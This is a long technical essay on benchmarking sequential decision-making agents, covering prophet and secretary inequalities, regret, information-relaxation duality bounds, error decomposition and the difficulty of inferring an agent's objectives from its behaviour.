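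*Prophet Inequalities for Mixtures of I.I.D. Random Variables* (Fischer and Schewior, 2026) includes a short proof that an agent can get the best offer with probability at least 1/e. Each offer has a random arrival time between 0 and 1. The agent rejects every offer before time t, then accepts the first one that beats all earlier offers. If the best offer arrives at a later time u, the agent gets it when the best of the earlier offers arrived before t, because no offer between t and u can then beat that earlier one. This has probability t/u. Averaging over u gives a success probability of at least −t ln t, which is highest at t = 1/e, where it equals 1/e.

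An agent may also have a distribution that it can't fully trust. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025) points out that the rule behind the 0.745 guarantee can fall to a ratio of nearly zero when the distribution is wrong. Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, prove that no rule can guarantee both 0.745 when the distribution is right and 1/e when it is wrong. Slightly wrong distributions may be among the hardest cases, because an agent would have to pass up good offers to detect the error.

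### Differences instead of ratios

Regret is the hindsight optimum minus the reward. Worst-case regret is meaningful only if the offers have a known range, usually from 0 to 1. Hill and Kertz showed in 1981 that an agent can keep its expected regret to at most 1/4 when offers are independent and come from known distributions. *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* (2026) derives the same bound from a new proof of the prophet inequality.

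The problems with the worst ratio differ from those with the worst regret. Suppose the first offer is always a, and the second is 1 with probability a and otherwise 0. The best agent averages a and the prophet averages 2a − a². The ratio is 1/(2 − a), which falls toward 0.5 as a approaches 0, where the agent's regret is negligible. The regret is a(1 − a), which is largest at a = 0.5. There the agent averages 0.5 and the prophet 0.75, giving a regret of 0.25 and a ratio of about 0.67.

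*Additively Competitive Secretaries* (Mahdian, Mao et al., 2026) applies regret to the secretary problem, in which the agent knows only the range of the values and that they arrive in random order. The 1/e rule has the best possible ratio, but its regret can be as high as 0.63. Its regret is high when one candidate is worth 1 and many others are worth almost nothing, because the agent often rejects the best candidate during the first 37% of interviews. A rule that starts with a threshold of 1 and lowers it steadily to 0 has a regret of at most 0.25.

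Mahdian and colleagues reduce the regret to 0.190 by also requiring that an accepted candidate be the best so far. The extra condition helps when one candidate is worth 1 and a crowd of others are worth about 0.5 each. With the threshold alone, the company takes someone from the crowd half the time. With the extra condition, it rejects members of the crowd who are slightly worse than an earlier one, and it gets the top candidate more than 66% of the time. No rule of this type can keep its regret below 0.171, and no rule of any type can keep it below 0.152.

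| What the agent knows | Best guaranteed ratio | Lowest guaranteed regret (values from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions of independent offers | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| One distribution, shared by all offers | about 0.745 | about 0.111 |
| Joint distribution of n correlated offers | 1/n | 1/e (about 0.37) |
| Only that the order is random | 1/e (about 0.37) | between 0.152 and 0.190 |

Mahdian and colleagues argue that differences suit money better than ratios do. Regrets from independent decisions can also be added into a meaningful total, while ratios generally can't. The choice of measure affects which agent looks better. In the secretary problem, the 1/e rule ranks above the declining threshold by worst ratio but well below it by worst regret.

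### Prophets and philosophers

Most agents know something about the distribution of offers, but not everything. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is in one of K possible worlds. The agent knows how likely each world is and what offers each produces, but not which world it is in, so every offer is also evidence about later offers.

Their paper compares two benchmarks, the prophet and the best policy for an agent that sees only the offers so far but has unlimited time to compute. *Online Matching* (2024), a survey, calls such an agent a philosopher because it has enough time to think. The philosopher's expected reward is the same-information optimum.

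One of their examples, with specific numbers filled in, has three offers. In the ordinary world, each offer is 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. In a rare world, which has probability 1 in 10,000, each offer is 100 with probability 99% and otherwise 1,000,000. If the first offer is nothing, the world must be the ordinary one, and the philosopher takes the next 100. If the first offer is 100, the probability of the rare world rises to about 1%, and the philosopher turns the 100 down because a 1% chance of being in the rare world is worth more.

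This policy averages about 5. An agent that ignores earlier offers when judging each new one can average only about 4, and the prophet averages about 6. The agent falls short of the prophet by about 2, half from failing to learn and half from lacking foresight. Its score of two thirds of the prophet's reward doesn't show that split.

The philosopher's policy is harder to compute than the prophet's choice because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of offers. Still, AmaniHamedani and colleagues prove that an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the philosopher's reward. For any fixed accuracy, it runs in polynomial time if the offers within each world are independent draws from a single distribution, and in slightly more than polynomial time otherwise.

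The algorithm starts from a rule that guarantees some fraction α of an upper bound on what any policy can earn. At first that bound is the expected value of the best offer, given the offers so far. The algorithm then randomizes between the old rule and a new one, which accepts the first offer to reach a randomly chosen fraction of the bound. If some offer comes close to the bound, the new rule tends to accept it. If none does, the bound was too high and the algorithm lowers it. Each round raises the guarantee from α to 1/(1 + ln(1/α)) of the lowered bound. Starting from the secretary rule's 0.37, repeated rounds raise the guarantee to 0.50, 0.59, 0.66 and on towards 1, while the bound falls from the prophet's reward towards the philosopher's.

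Against the prophet, even unlimited computing time doesn't help much. If the offers within each world come from a single distribution, AmaniHamedani and colleagues show that the best guarantee exceeds 1/e by at least a constant times 1/K² and at most a constant times 1/√K. Fischer and Schewior independently narrowed this range to roughly 1/K^(2/3). The hard cases contain a series of worlds, each with a rare top prize far larger than anything in the world before. An agent can't tell whether the best offer so far is the top prize of a poor world or a minor prize in a rich one.

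The limits are stricter when distributions may differ from offer to offer within a world. With K possible worlds, no rule can then guarantee more than 1/K of the prophet's reward, though some rule guarantees 1/(2K). If offers may also be correlated within each world, the best guarantee is 1/n for n offers. On some tasks with ten possible worlds, flawless play therefore earns only about a tenth of what the prophet earns. Scoring agents against the prophet on such a task would mostly measure how hard the worlds are to tell apart.

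The philosopher is therefore the better yardstick for an agent without foresight, when an evaluator can compute it. This is easy for the classic problem, where independent offers arrive in a fixed order. *Prophet Secretary Against the Online Optimal* (2023) notes that one can work backwards from the last offer, but that the same calculation becomes exponentially large if the order is random.

The new algorithm works on a wider range of tasks, but it must be able to look up exact probabilities and expected maximums for any history. AmaniHamedani and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 6/7 of the philosopher's reward if it has only random samples of how a history might continue, even when there is only one world. This limit applies to an evaluator whose simulator produces samples but no probabilities, though a reference built from samples may still do well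 on a particular task.

For some other types of decision, good approximations are too hard to compute in the worst case. According to *Online Matching*, when an agent has to match arrivals to partners as they arrive, getting within about 0.1% of the philosopher is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* (2024) calls the philosopher's reward a natural benchmark and says that researchers have neglected it largely because it is harder to analyse than the hindsight optimum. The prophet is therefore prominent in the literature in large part because it is mathematically convenient, so its prominence is weak evidence that it is the right standard for judging an agent.

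### What a score of one half means

These constants are not pass marks for agents, because a guarantee describes what one rule achieves across all problems of a type, while a benchmark score describes one agent's performance on particular problems. Whether an agent earns above or below half of the prophet's reward therefore does not show by itself whether it has done well.

Similar scores can reflect very different play. If an offer of 1 is followed by a one-in-ten chance of 10, an agent that plays perfectly scores 0.53. If the second offer is instead a certain 2, an agent that takes the first scores 0.5, although it could easily have had twice as much. An agent can also beat the guarantee with a poor rule. Suppose two offers are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that the prophet averages 2/3. An agent that always takes the first offer, without looking at it, averages 1/2 and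 scores 0.75. This is above the 0.745 guarantee for offers from one known distribution, but the best rule, which takes the first offer only if it exceeds 1/2, scores 0.94.

Individual runs are also hard to judge by these guarantees. Suppose the ski season lasts 1 day with probability 0.05 and 100 days with probability 0.95. Buying at once for 10 is the best policy, but a skier who follows it pays ten times the hindsight optimum when the season lasts 1 day. An evaluator who applied ski rental's factor of 2 to each season would penalize that skier and approve of the break-even rule, even though that rule costs 18.1 on average.

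For many tasks, no policy can guarantee a positive fraction of the hindsight optimum. Suppose a shop buys units at 6 and sells them at 10, and that demand is 0 or 100 with equal probability. Each unit brings in 5 on average and costs 6, so the shop does best to order nothing, which earns 0. A clairvoyant who knows the demand before ordering earns 200 on average.

When a guarantee applies, an evaluator can use it as a lower bound on the same-information optimum. Suppose a task offers independent draws from known distributions, the agent may accept one, and the prophet averages 100. An agent could average at least 50 by accepting the first draw above a well-chosen threshold, so the same-information optimum is between 50 and 100. An agent that averages 45 could therefore have averaged at least 5 more. For an agent that averages 60, the avoidable shortfall could be anything from 0 to 40.

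## Tightening the bound by charging for foresight

If an agent's avoidable shortfall could be anything from 0 to 40, an evaluator can't tell whether the agent is flawless or poor. The same-information optimum would settle this, but it often takes too much computation to find. Information relaxation takes less computation and lowers the upper bound. The planner still sees the future, as the clairvoyant does, but the evaluator subtracts a penalty from its score to cancel some or all of the benefit.

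The method comes from finance. The holder of an American option may exercise it on any day until it expires, and a holder who could foresee prices would earn far more than the option is worth. Rogers (2002), in *Monte Carlo Valuation of American Options*, and Haugh and Kogan (2004), in *Pricing American Options*, independently found ways to correct for the advantage of foresight. In 2010, Brown, Smith and Sun extended the idea to sequential decisions in general. Their work was motivated in part by natural gas storage, where researchers had workable trading policies but could not tell whether much better ones existed.

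### Charging the prophet

In the earlier choice between a certain 1 and a later one-in-ten chance of 10, the prophet averages 1.9 and an agent without foresight averages at most 1.

Now suppose that anyone who turns down the first offer is charged the second offer minus its mean of 1. The charge is 9 if the 10 arrives and −1, a refund, if nothing arrives. An agent without foresight must decide before it knows which will happen, so if it waits, its average charge is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and its average reward is unchanged. But a prophet who waits only when the 10 is coming is charged 9 every time it waits.

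After the charge, waiting yields 1 in either future (10 − 9 or 0 + 1), the same as taking the first offer. Foresight no longer helps, so the bound falls from 1.9 to 1.

An evaluator will rarely find the perfect charge. At 80% of the perfect charge, waiting yields 2.8 when the 10 is coming and 0.8 when it isn't. The prophet therefore waits when the 10 is coming and otherwise takes the 1, which gives a bound of 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.18. Overcharging also loosens the bound. At 150% of the perfect charge, the prophet takes the 1 when the 10 is coming and otherwise waits to collect a refund of 1.5, which gives a bound of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.45. None of these bounds is below 1, the most that an agent without foresight can average.

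### Why the bound remains valid

Let z(a, ω) be the total charge for taking the actions a in the future ω. The charge must average zero for every policy π that obeys the no-foresight rule. For any such policy,

E[r(π, ω)] = E[r(π, ω) − z(π, ω)] ≤ E[max (r(a, ω) − z(a, ω))].

The equality holds because the charge averages zero. The inequality holds because the planner on the right could copy π. Both steps apply to every policy without foresight, including the best one, so the right-hand side is at least the same-information optimum S. This result is called weak duality. With a charge of zero, it gives the ordinary clairvoyant bound.

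An evaluator can build a valid charge from any estimate of how much a position is worth. At each step, the charge is the estimated value after the step minus the average value the agent should have expected beforehand, given what it had seen. This difference averages zero for any agent that chose the action without knowing what would happen next, so the bound stays valid even if the estimate is bad, though it will be looser.

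### The ideal charge

Strong duality is the further result that some charge brings the bound down to exactly S. The ideal charge uses the true values. Let rₜ be the reward at step t, and let Vₜ be the best expected reward from step t onward for an agent that knows only what it has seen. The charge at step t is

zₜ = (rₜ + Vₜ₊₁) − Eₜ[rₜ + Vₜ₊₁],

where Eₜ averages over everything the agent does not yet know at step t.

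Subtracting this charge from the step's reward leaves the planner with Eₜ[rₜ + Vₜ₊₁] − Vₜ₊₁. Since Vₜ is the maximum of Eₜ[rₜ + Vₜ₊₁] over all actions, the planner keeps at most Vₜ − Vₜ₊₁. Summing this bound over all steps cancels the intermediate values and leaves V₁, which is S. The planner therefore gets at most S in any future, and it gets exactly S by following the best policy without foresight, so one simulated history would be enough to find S.

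Anyone who knew the true values would not need a bound, so in practice evaluators use approximate ones. Brown and Smith point out that these approximations need to be accurate only about the surprise at each step, not about the values' overall level. Even a charge that covers only the luck in the current step's reward can work well.

In the weekend shop example, any fair stays for both days, and the best agent averages a profit of 400 while the clairvoyant planner averages 576. Suppose we charge the planner each day's actual profit minus the profit the shopkeeper should have expected from that order. The planner then keeps at most 520 on a fair weekend and 280 on a quiet one, for an average of exactly 400, the same as the best agent's.

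Brown and Smith tested this simple charge on an inventory problem with five periods. Expected demand totals 124 units, which cost 2 each, so a clairvoyant buyer spends 248 on average, however variable demand is. When demand varies moderately, the best policy costs 294 and the bound with the charge is 293. When demand varies much more, the best policy costs 607. The plain bound of 248 is only 41% of that, but the bound with the charge is 600, or 99%.

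### From a bound to a bracket

To apply the method to an agent, an evaluator goes through four steps:

1. Simulate many histories of the task.
2. For each history, find the actions that would have earned the most after charges, using full knowledge of that history.
3. Average the results to get the bound, U.
4. Run the agent and the best known policy without foresight on the same task to get their mean rewards, R and B.

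The same-information optimum S lies between B and U, so the agent's avoidable shortfall, S − R, lies between B − R and U − R. If no known policy beats the agent, the lower end is zero.

One of Brown and Smith's examples shows how narrow this range can be. A retailer has five products and room to display one of them in each of 12 periods. It doesn't know how popular each product is and can learn only by displaying it. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Brown and Smith base the charge on an easier one in which the retailer may display any number of products but pays rent for shelf space.

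| Decision-maker | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Clairvoyant, no charge | 277 |
| Clairvoyant, with the charge | 228 |
| Best known policy | 224 |
| Policy that always displays the product with the highest expected demand | 210 |

Suppose the last policy is the agent under evaluation. It falls 67 short of the clairvoyant, but it could have avoided only 14 to 18 of that. The EVPI is between 49 and 53, so the agent could not have avoided roughly three quarters of the shortfall without knowing the future. These are simulation averages, with a standard error of about 4 for the plain clairvoyant and less than 1 for the others.

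With 50 products and room for ten, the plain clairvoyant earns 33% more than the best known policy, while the bound with the charge is less than 1% above it. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, also use charges to prove that some policies come arbitrarily close to the best as the problem grows. Without a charge, perfect information is often so valuable that comparing a policy with the hindsight optimum cannot show that the policy is close to the best.

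The same charges can make the agent's score less noisy. The evaluator subtracts from each run's score the charge for the actions the agent took. This doesn't change the average for an agent without foresight, but it can remove much of the variation due to luck. In the two-offer problem, an agent that waits gets 10 or nothing before the charge and exactly 1 after it. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (El Shar and Jiang, 2020) subtracts the charges so that, on any one history, a policy's adjusted reward never exceeds the planner's. Reducing noise this way could save an evaluator a good deal of money when each run is expensive.

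The planner's actions can also suggest where a policy goes wrong. In an inventory problem where demand could fall without warning, Brown, Smith and Sun noticed that the planner ordered less than a short-sighted ordering rule just before demand fell. The rule could not be made to copy the planner, which was using foresight. But the comparison suggested that the rule left out the risk of a fall, and they improved it by including that risk.

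### Bandits and hidden states

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and it learns about an option only by trying it. Researchers usually compare the agent with a planner who knows the true averages and always picks the best option. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2018) shows that this benchmark is a clairvoyant bound with a charge for foresight. The charge cancels the benefit of foreseeing the luck in individual rewards, but the planner still benefits from knowing the averages, which no agent could learn exactly in a limited number of tries.

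The paper's stricter charge removes more of the planner's advantage. Each time the planner picks an option, it earns only the average reward an agent would have estimated for that option from the earlier tries. In a test with five options and 500 tries, one of the paper's policies earned 88% of the usual benchmark and 94% of the stricter bound, so about half of its apparent shortfall was unavoidable.

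The method also works when the agent can't see the present state. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli (2017), in *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to a robot that must reach a target in a maze without knowing exactly where it is, and to devices that share a communication channel. They build the charges from standard estimates of a position's value that are known to be too high, and the resulting bound is never looser than the original estimate. In their experiments, the gap between the best policy and the bound shrank by as much as 85%. For the robot, the gap became so small that they consider the problem essentially solved.

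In such tasks the evaluator has to calculate the charge from the agent's belief, not from the true state. *Hamiltonian Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) extends the method to costs that build up continuously between observations. It states explicitly that the planner sees future observations, but that the expected values in its charge still come from the forecast the agent would have made.

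If the belief is hard to compute, the evaluator may calculate the charge as if the agent could see the state. Brown and Smith prove that the bound is still valid, but it can't fall below what an agent that saw the state could earn. In the shop with the fair, the bound can't be lower than 240, although a shopkeeper without the calendar can earn only 160.

### What the method requires

The evaluator needs the right probabilities as well as recorded histories, because a charge depends on what the agent should have expected. If the probabilities are wrong, a good agent can beat the supposed upper bound. Suppose an evaluator believes that the second offer is 10 with probability 0.1, when the true probability is 0.3. The evaluator charges the second offer minus 1 and gets a bound of 1, but an agent that always waits averages 3.

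A simulator that produces only samples is enough to compute the bound if the samples come from the right distribution. El Shar and Jiang prove that the bound stays valid on average when the expected values in the charge are estimated from fresh samples. Estimating them loosens the bound and takes more computation.

The planner's problem must also be solvable for each history, and a better charge can make it harder. Without a charge, the clairvoyant retailer displays the products that will sell best in each period. With one, the planner also has to track what the retailer would have learned from each display. For the 50-product problem, Brown and Smith's computer took about 0.1 seconds per history when the planner knew all demands, and about two minutes when the planner knew only how popular each product was and so still faced uncertainty about demand. Min and colleagues left their most elaborate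 charge out of the five-option test because its computation grows with the fifth power of the number of tries.

A poor charge still leaves the bound loose. In the 50-product problem, a charge for current luck alone gives a bound 11% above the best known policy, because the charge ignores the value of learning which products are popular. An evaluator who sees a large gap between a policy and the bound can't tell whether it comes from a bad policy or a poor charge.

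Chen, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, improve the charge over repeated rounds by using the bounds from one round as the value estimates for the next. They prove that for tasks of fixed length this reaches the true optimum in a finite number of rounds. Large problems require approximations in each round, which can make the procedure diverge if the evaluator samples too few states.

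AI researchers have used the method to build agents as well as to evaluate them. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017), Jiang, Al-Kanj and Powell describe a planning program that skips any action whose upper bound is below the estimated value of the best action found so far. They tested it on the choices of a ride-sharing driver, using data from 7,000 trips in New Jersey. El Shar and Jiang use upper and lower bounds to correct an agent's value estimates while it learns.

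In a two-player zero-sum game, an evaluator can fix one player's strategy and bound how well the other could do against it. Haugh and Wang (2014), in *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games*, do this for each player in turn to get lower and upper bounds on the game's value.

None of these works scores a language-model agent. The method should suit tasks with a known simulator and a limited set of actions, such as the supply-chain decisions in Deb and Krishnan's benchmark. There, the simulations used for the same-information reference could also provide the value estimates for a charge. The method would be much harder to apply where the agent writes free text to a person or another model, because the evaluator would have to search over every message the agent could have sent and simulate the replies.

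## Splitting the shortfall, and what behaviour alone cannot reveal

Suppose an evaluator has found the same-information optimum, either exactly or with a good penalty for foresight. In the shop, this optimum is 160 a day, and a new agent running the shop averages 60. The evaluator knows that the agent could have earned 100 more a day without foresight, but not whether it needs better forecasts, better planning or a different objective.

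### Three terms that add up

The evaluator can learn more by asking the agent what it expects. Suppose the agent gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a demand of 20, 60 and 100, although the sales records support 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the agent were right, units 21 to 60 would each sell 30% of the time and bring in 3 on average, less than their unit cost of 4. An agent with these beliefs should therefore order 20 units, which always sell and earn 120. This agent orders only half as many, and its 10 units earn 60.

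As before, W is the clairvoyant bound, S is the same-information optimum and R is the agent's expected reward. Let Q be the expected reward from the action that would be best if the agent's beliefs were correct. The beliefs determine only which action this is, and the evaluator works out its reward with the true probabilities. Then

W − R = (W − S) + (S − Q) + (Q − R).

This agent's shortfall of 228 is the sum of the EVPI (128), forecasting error (40), and the 60 it lost by not acting on its own beliefs as the stated objective requires. That 60 includes both policy error and objective error.

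Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the last two terms to language models in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calling them belief loss and optimisation residual. They give a model some evidence and ask it for a probability. In a separate conversation, they give it the same evidence and the penalty for each kind of mistake, and ask for a yes-or-no decision. They construct the tasks so that the correct probability is known.

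The clairvoyant appears only in W − S, so a tighter upper bound shrinks that term without changing S − Q or Q − R, and it can't show what the agent did wrong. To find that out, the evaluator needs the true model of the task, the agent's beliefs and the exact objective behind the score. Dividing Q − R into policy error and objective error also requires knowing what the agent was trying to achieve.

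Wrong beliefs cause a loss only if they change the action. An agent that believes the probabilities are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.2 still orders 60 units and loses nothing. If the selling price fell to 8.50, the same beliefs would lead it to order 20 and lose 10 a day. A forecasting error of zero on one task therefore doesn't show that an agent forecasts well. Sun and colleagues test each model at nine different cost ratios, which gives wrong beliefs more chances to change the action.

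An agent's reported beliefs may also differ from the ones it acts on. Suppose an agent reports the mistaken beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 but orders 60 units. It earns 160 and has no avoidable shortfall, yet the formula gives a forecasting error of 40 and a policy error of −40. The agent may have acted on better beliefs than it reported, or it may always order three times what its beliefs recommend. Sun and colleagues found a negative average residual in one of their tests of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and suggest that its actions sometimes made up for errors in its beliefs.

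When decisions come in stages, an agent's ignorance can result from a policy error. In the version of the shop where the fair's calendar costs 30, the best policy is to buy it and earn 210. An agent that knows the odds but never buys the calendar averages 160. Its beliefs each morning are as good as its observations allow, so it makes no forecasting error. The whole loss of 50 comes from its decision not to buy the calendar.

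### Which correction comes first

The figures of 40 and 60 for the agent that orders 10 units depend on the arbitrary choice to correct the agent's ordering rule before its beliefs. With the rule corrected, the agent orders 20 units and earns 120, a gain of 60. With the beliefs corrected as well, it orders 60 and earns 160, a further gain of 40.

Now suppose someone corrects the beliefs first. Under the correct beliefs, the recommended order is 60 units, but the agent still halves it and orders 30. It earns 130, a gain of 70. Correcting the rule then adds only 30.

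| Order of correction | Gain from correcting beliefs | Gain from correcting the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, beliefs last | 40 | 60 |
| Beliefs first, rule last | 70 | 30 |
| Average of the two | 55 | 45 |

The split depends on which error is corrected first, because the two errors overlap. Units 11 to 20 always sell and are worth 60 in total. Either correction alone makes the agent order them, so whichever comes first gets credit for the 60.

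Sun and colleagues correct beliefs last, which is convenient because the evaluator can calculate Q from the agent's reported beliefs without running the agent again. Correcting beliefs first requires finding out what the agent would do with the right probabilities, usually by giving it those probabilities and observing what it does.

Averaging the two orders gives 55 for beliefs and 45 for the rule. Game theorists call this kind of average a Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. The shares always add up to the total, and nobody has to choose an order. But neither share equals the gain from an actual correction. Correcting the agent's beliefs alone gains 70, correcting its rule alone gains 60, and correcting both gains 100. A developer who can make only one correction should compare 70 with 60, and one who has already corrected the rule can expect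 only 40 more from correcting the beliefs.

The average is even less helpful when errors cancel out. The agent that orders three times the best quantity under its mistaken beliefs happens to order the ideal 60 units. If someone corrects only its beliefs, it orders 180 units and loses 240 a day. The average then assigns −180 to forecasting and 180 to the rule, even though the agent had no avoidable shortfall. Reporting the agent's reward after each correction separately and after both is more informative.

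### Three reasons to order 20 units

The evaluator often has only a record of what the agent did. The earlier agent's average of 120 a day doesn't show whether it ordered too little or too much, because orders of 20 and 80 both earn 120. Even if the records show that it ordered 20 units every morning, at least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | How the agent values each of units 21 to 60 | Price above which it orders 60 |
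|---|---|---|
| It has the wrong beliefs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and wants profit | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 13.33 |
| It has the right beliefs but dislikes waste, as if each unsold unit cost it another 3 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 | 11 |
| It has the right beliefs and wants profit, but multiplies by the profit margin of 6 instead of the price of 10 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 12 |

In each case the value is below the cost of 4, so the agent orders only the 20 units that are sure to sell. More days of the same records won't show which explanation is right, because all three agents would keep ordering 20 units. Even measuring the agent's beliefs would identify only the agent whose beliefs are wrong. The other two would both have no forecasting error and a Q − R of 40.

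Changing the price would distinguish these particular agents. At 11.50, for example, only the agent that dislikes waste orders 60. But if that agent disliked each unsold unit as much as losing 4 instead of 3, it would order exactly what the miscalculating agent orders at every price between 8 and 24. An experiment can rule out some explanations, but whether only one remains depends on which ones the evaluator considered.

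An evaluator who assumes enough about the agent can infer its beliefs or preferences from its choices. If the agent maximises profit without error, a switch to 60 units at a price of 13.33 means that it thinks the extra units have a 30% chance of selling. If the agent instead has the right beliefs and makes no mistakes, the same switch means that its dislike of waste is equivalent to a penalty of about 5.33 per unsold unit.

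*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer what decision-makers want from what they do. Researchers in both usually assume that people act to maximise an expected reward, but even then, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, in a model common to both fields, the decision-maker chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If the decision-maker cares only about the present, setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often they take it makes the model fit any behaviour.

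This ambiguity doesn't matter for every purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who only wants to imitate a decision-maker doesn't need to know its true intentions, as long as the inferred ones help with the imitation. An evaluator can likewise use any of the three explanations to predict tomorrow's order, but needs the right one to fix the agent.

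### Any objective can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem arises much more generally. They describe a decision-maker by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all of the decision-maker's skills, biases and mistakes. Together, p and R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, and so knows what the decision-maker would do in any situation. Further observation therefore adds nothing.

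Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. The shop agent's orders are therefore consistent with the goal of making a profit, creating waste or going bankrupt.

Other ambiguities are less serious. Behaviour can't reveal the scale of the rewards, but this is harmless because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. If a perfectly rational decision-maker's behaviour in one environment fits several objectives, watching it in enough other environments can identify its objective, apart from the scale. But if the decision-maker may be irrational in unknown ways, watching it in more environments may not help.

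Acting on a guess about the objective can lead to high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, about agents that see a corrupted version of their reward, to show that when someone acts for a person whose objective they don't know, any policy they choose has at least half of the largest possible regret under some possible objective.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

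A planner that ignores its reward function seems contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then show that several contrived explanations are among the simplest:

- The planner always follows π, and the reward is zero whatever happens.
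- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to produce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each contrived explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so its length is close to the minimum.

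Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation produces another explanation that fits the same behaviour. An agent that tries to make money and does it fairly well behaves exactly like one that tries to lose money and does it very badly. The programs that describe these two agents are nearly the same length, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't distinguish an agent's objective from its opposite.

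Favouring programs that run quickly does not help either, because the contrived explanations can run about as fast as π. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows the explanation in which every reward is zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the ones in which the planner picks the action with the highest or lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complex than the contrived ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the contrived ones. Their evidence is that people's judgements about what counts as irrational are intricate, differ between cultures and can change with the order of the questions, and that nobody has found a simple formula for them.

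This is the weakest part of the argument. A very complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, because a program that reproduces everything a person does might have to include the person's aims and habits of thought. But the inference would still fail, because a little extra code would turn the sensible explanation into the contrived ones or the mirror image. The sensible one would then be only slightly shorter than the others, and switching to another programming language could reverse the result.

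Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires what they call normative assumptions, about what the decision-maker is likely to want or how it is likely to fall short of rationality. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. An evaluator who treats all of Q − R as policy error also makes one, by assuming that the agent was trying to get a high score.

Looking inside the decision-maker may help. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens. Alice may want the money and judge from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want Bob to win and judge from his confident play that he has the tens. Opposite objectives combined with opposite beliefs lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could check whether it estimated her chances from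 the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the reader would also need to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represented it.

Studies of human decisions show how much depends on the choice of assumptions. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) say that a decision can go wrong because people misunderstand their options, have the wrong aims or fail to pick the best option for their aims. They doubt that anyone could objectively prove a person's aims wrong if that person understood the options and chose the best one for those aims. Evaluators of AI agents are in a slightly better position because the score defines what the agent should have aimed for, but they still have to find out what it did aim for.

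In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting poor choices and got conflicting results about people's reluctance to take small gambles. When they checked whether people understood the task, they found no sign that the reluctance was a mistake. When they looked for the same pattern in similar tasks without risk, where it would clearly be wrong, the results implied that it was a mistake. People's stated confidence in their choices instead implied that those without the reluctance were making a mistake.

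### Mistakes that no stable objective explains

Under some assumptions, behaviour does reveal part of the answer. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) studies judges in New York City who decide whether to release defendants before trial, based on the risk that they will fail to appear in court. Researchers don't know how a judge weighs an unnecessary detention against a missed court date, what the judge noticed in the courtroom, or whether detained defendants would have come to court.

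Rambachan concludes that a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes only if no combination of plausible preferences and private information could make the judge's choices optimal under accurate beliefs. Without further assumptions, this test could not identify mistakes by any judge. If a judge's preferences may vary with every recorded characteristic of a defendant, some set of preferences will generally fit the choices. If detained defendants could have behaved in any way had they been released, the judge might have had private information that predicted their behaviour perfectly.

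Rambachan therefore makes two assumptions. The first is that some characteristics, such as a history of missing court dates, affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not how much the judge minds each kind of error. The second is an upper limit on how many of the detained defendants would have missed court. Rambachan derives this limit from the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

The test then checks whether the judge released riskier defendants while detaining safer ones. Suppose two groups of defendants are alike in everything that might affect the judge's preferences. In the first group, 40% of those released miss court, while in the second, at most 25% of those detained would have missed it. The judge could do better by releasing fewer of the first group and more of the second, however the judge weighs the two kinds of error. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges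 made such mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges responded too little to the difference between very low-risk and very high-risk defendants.

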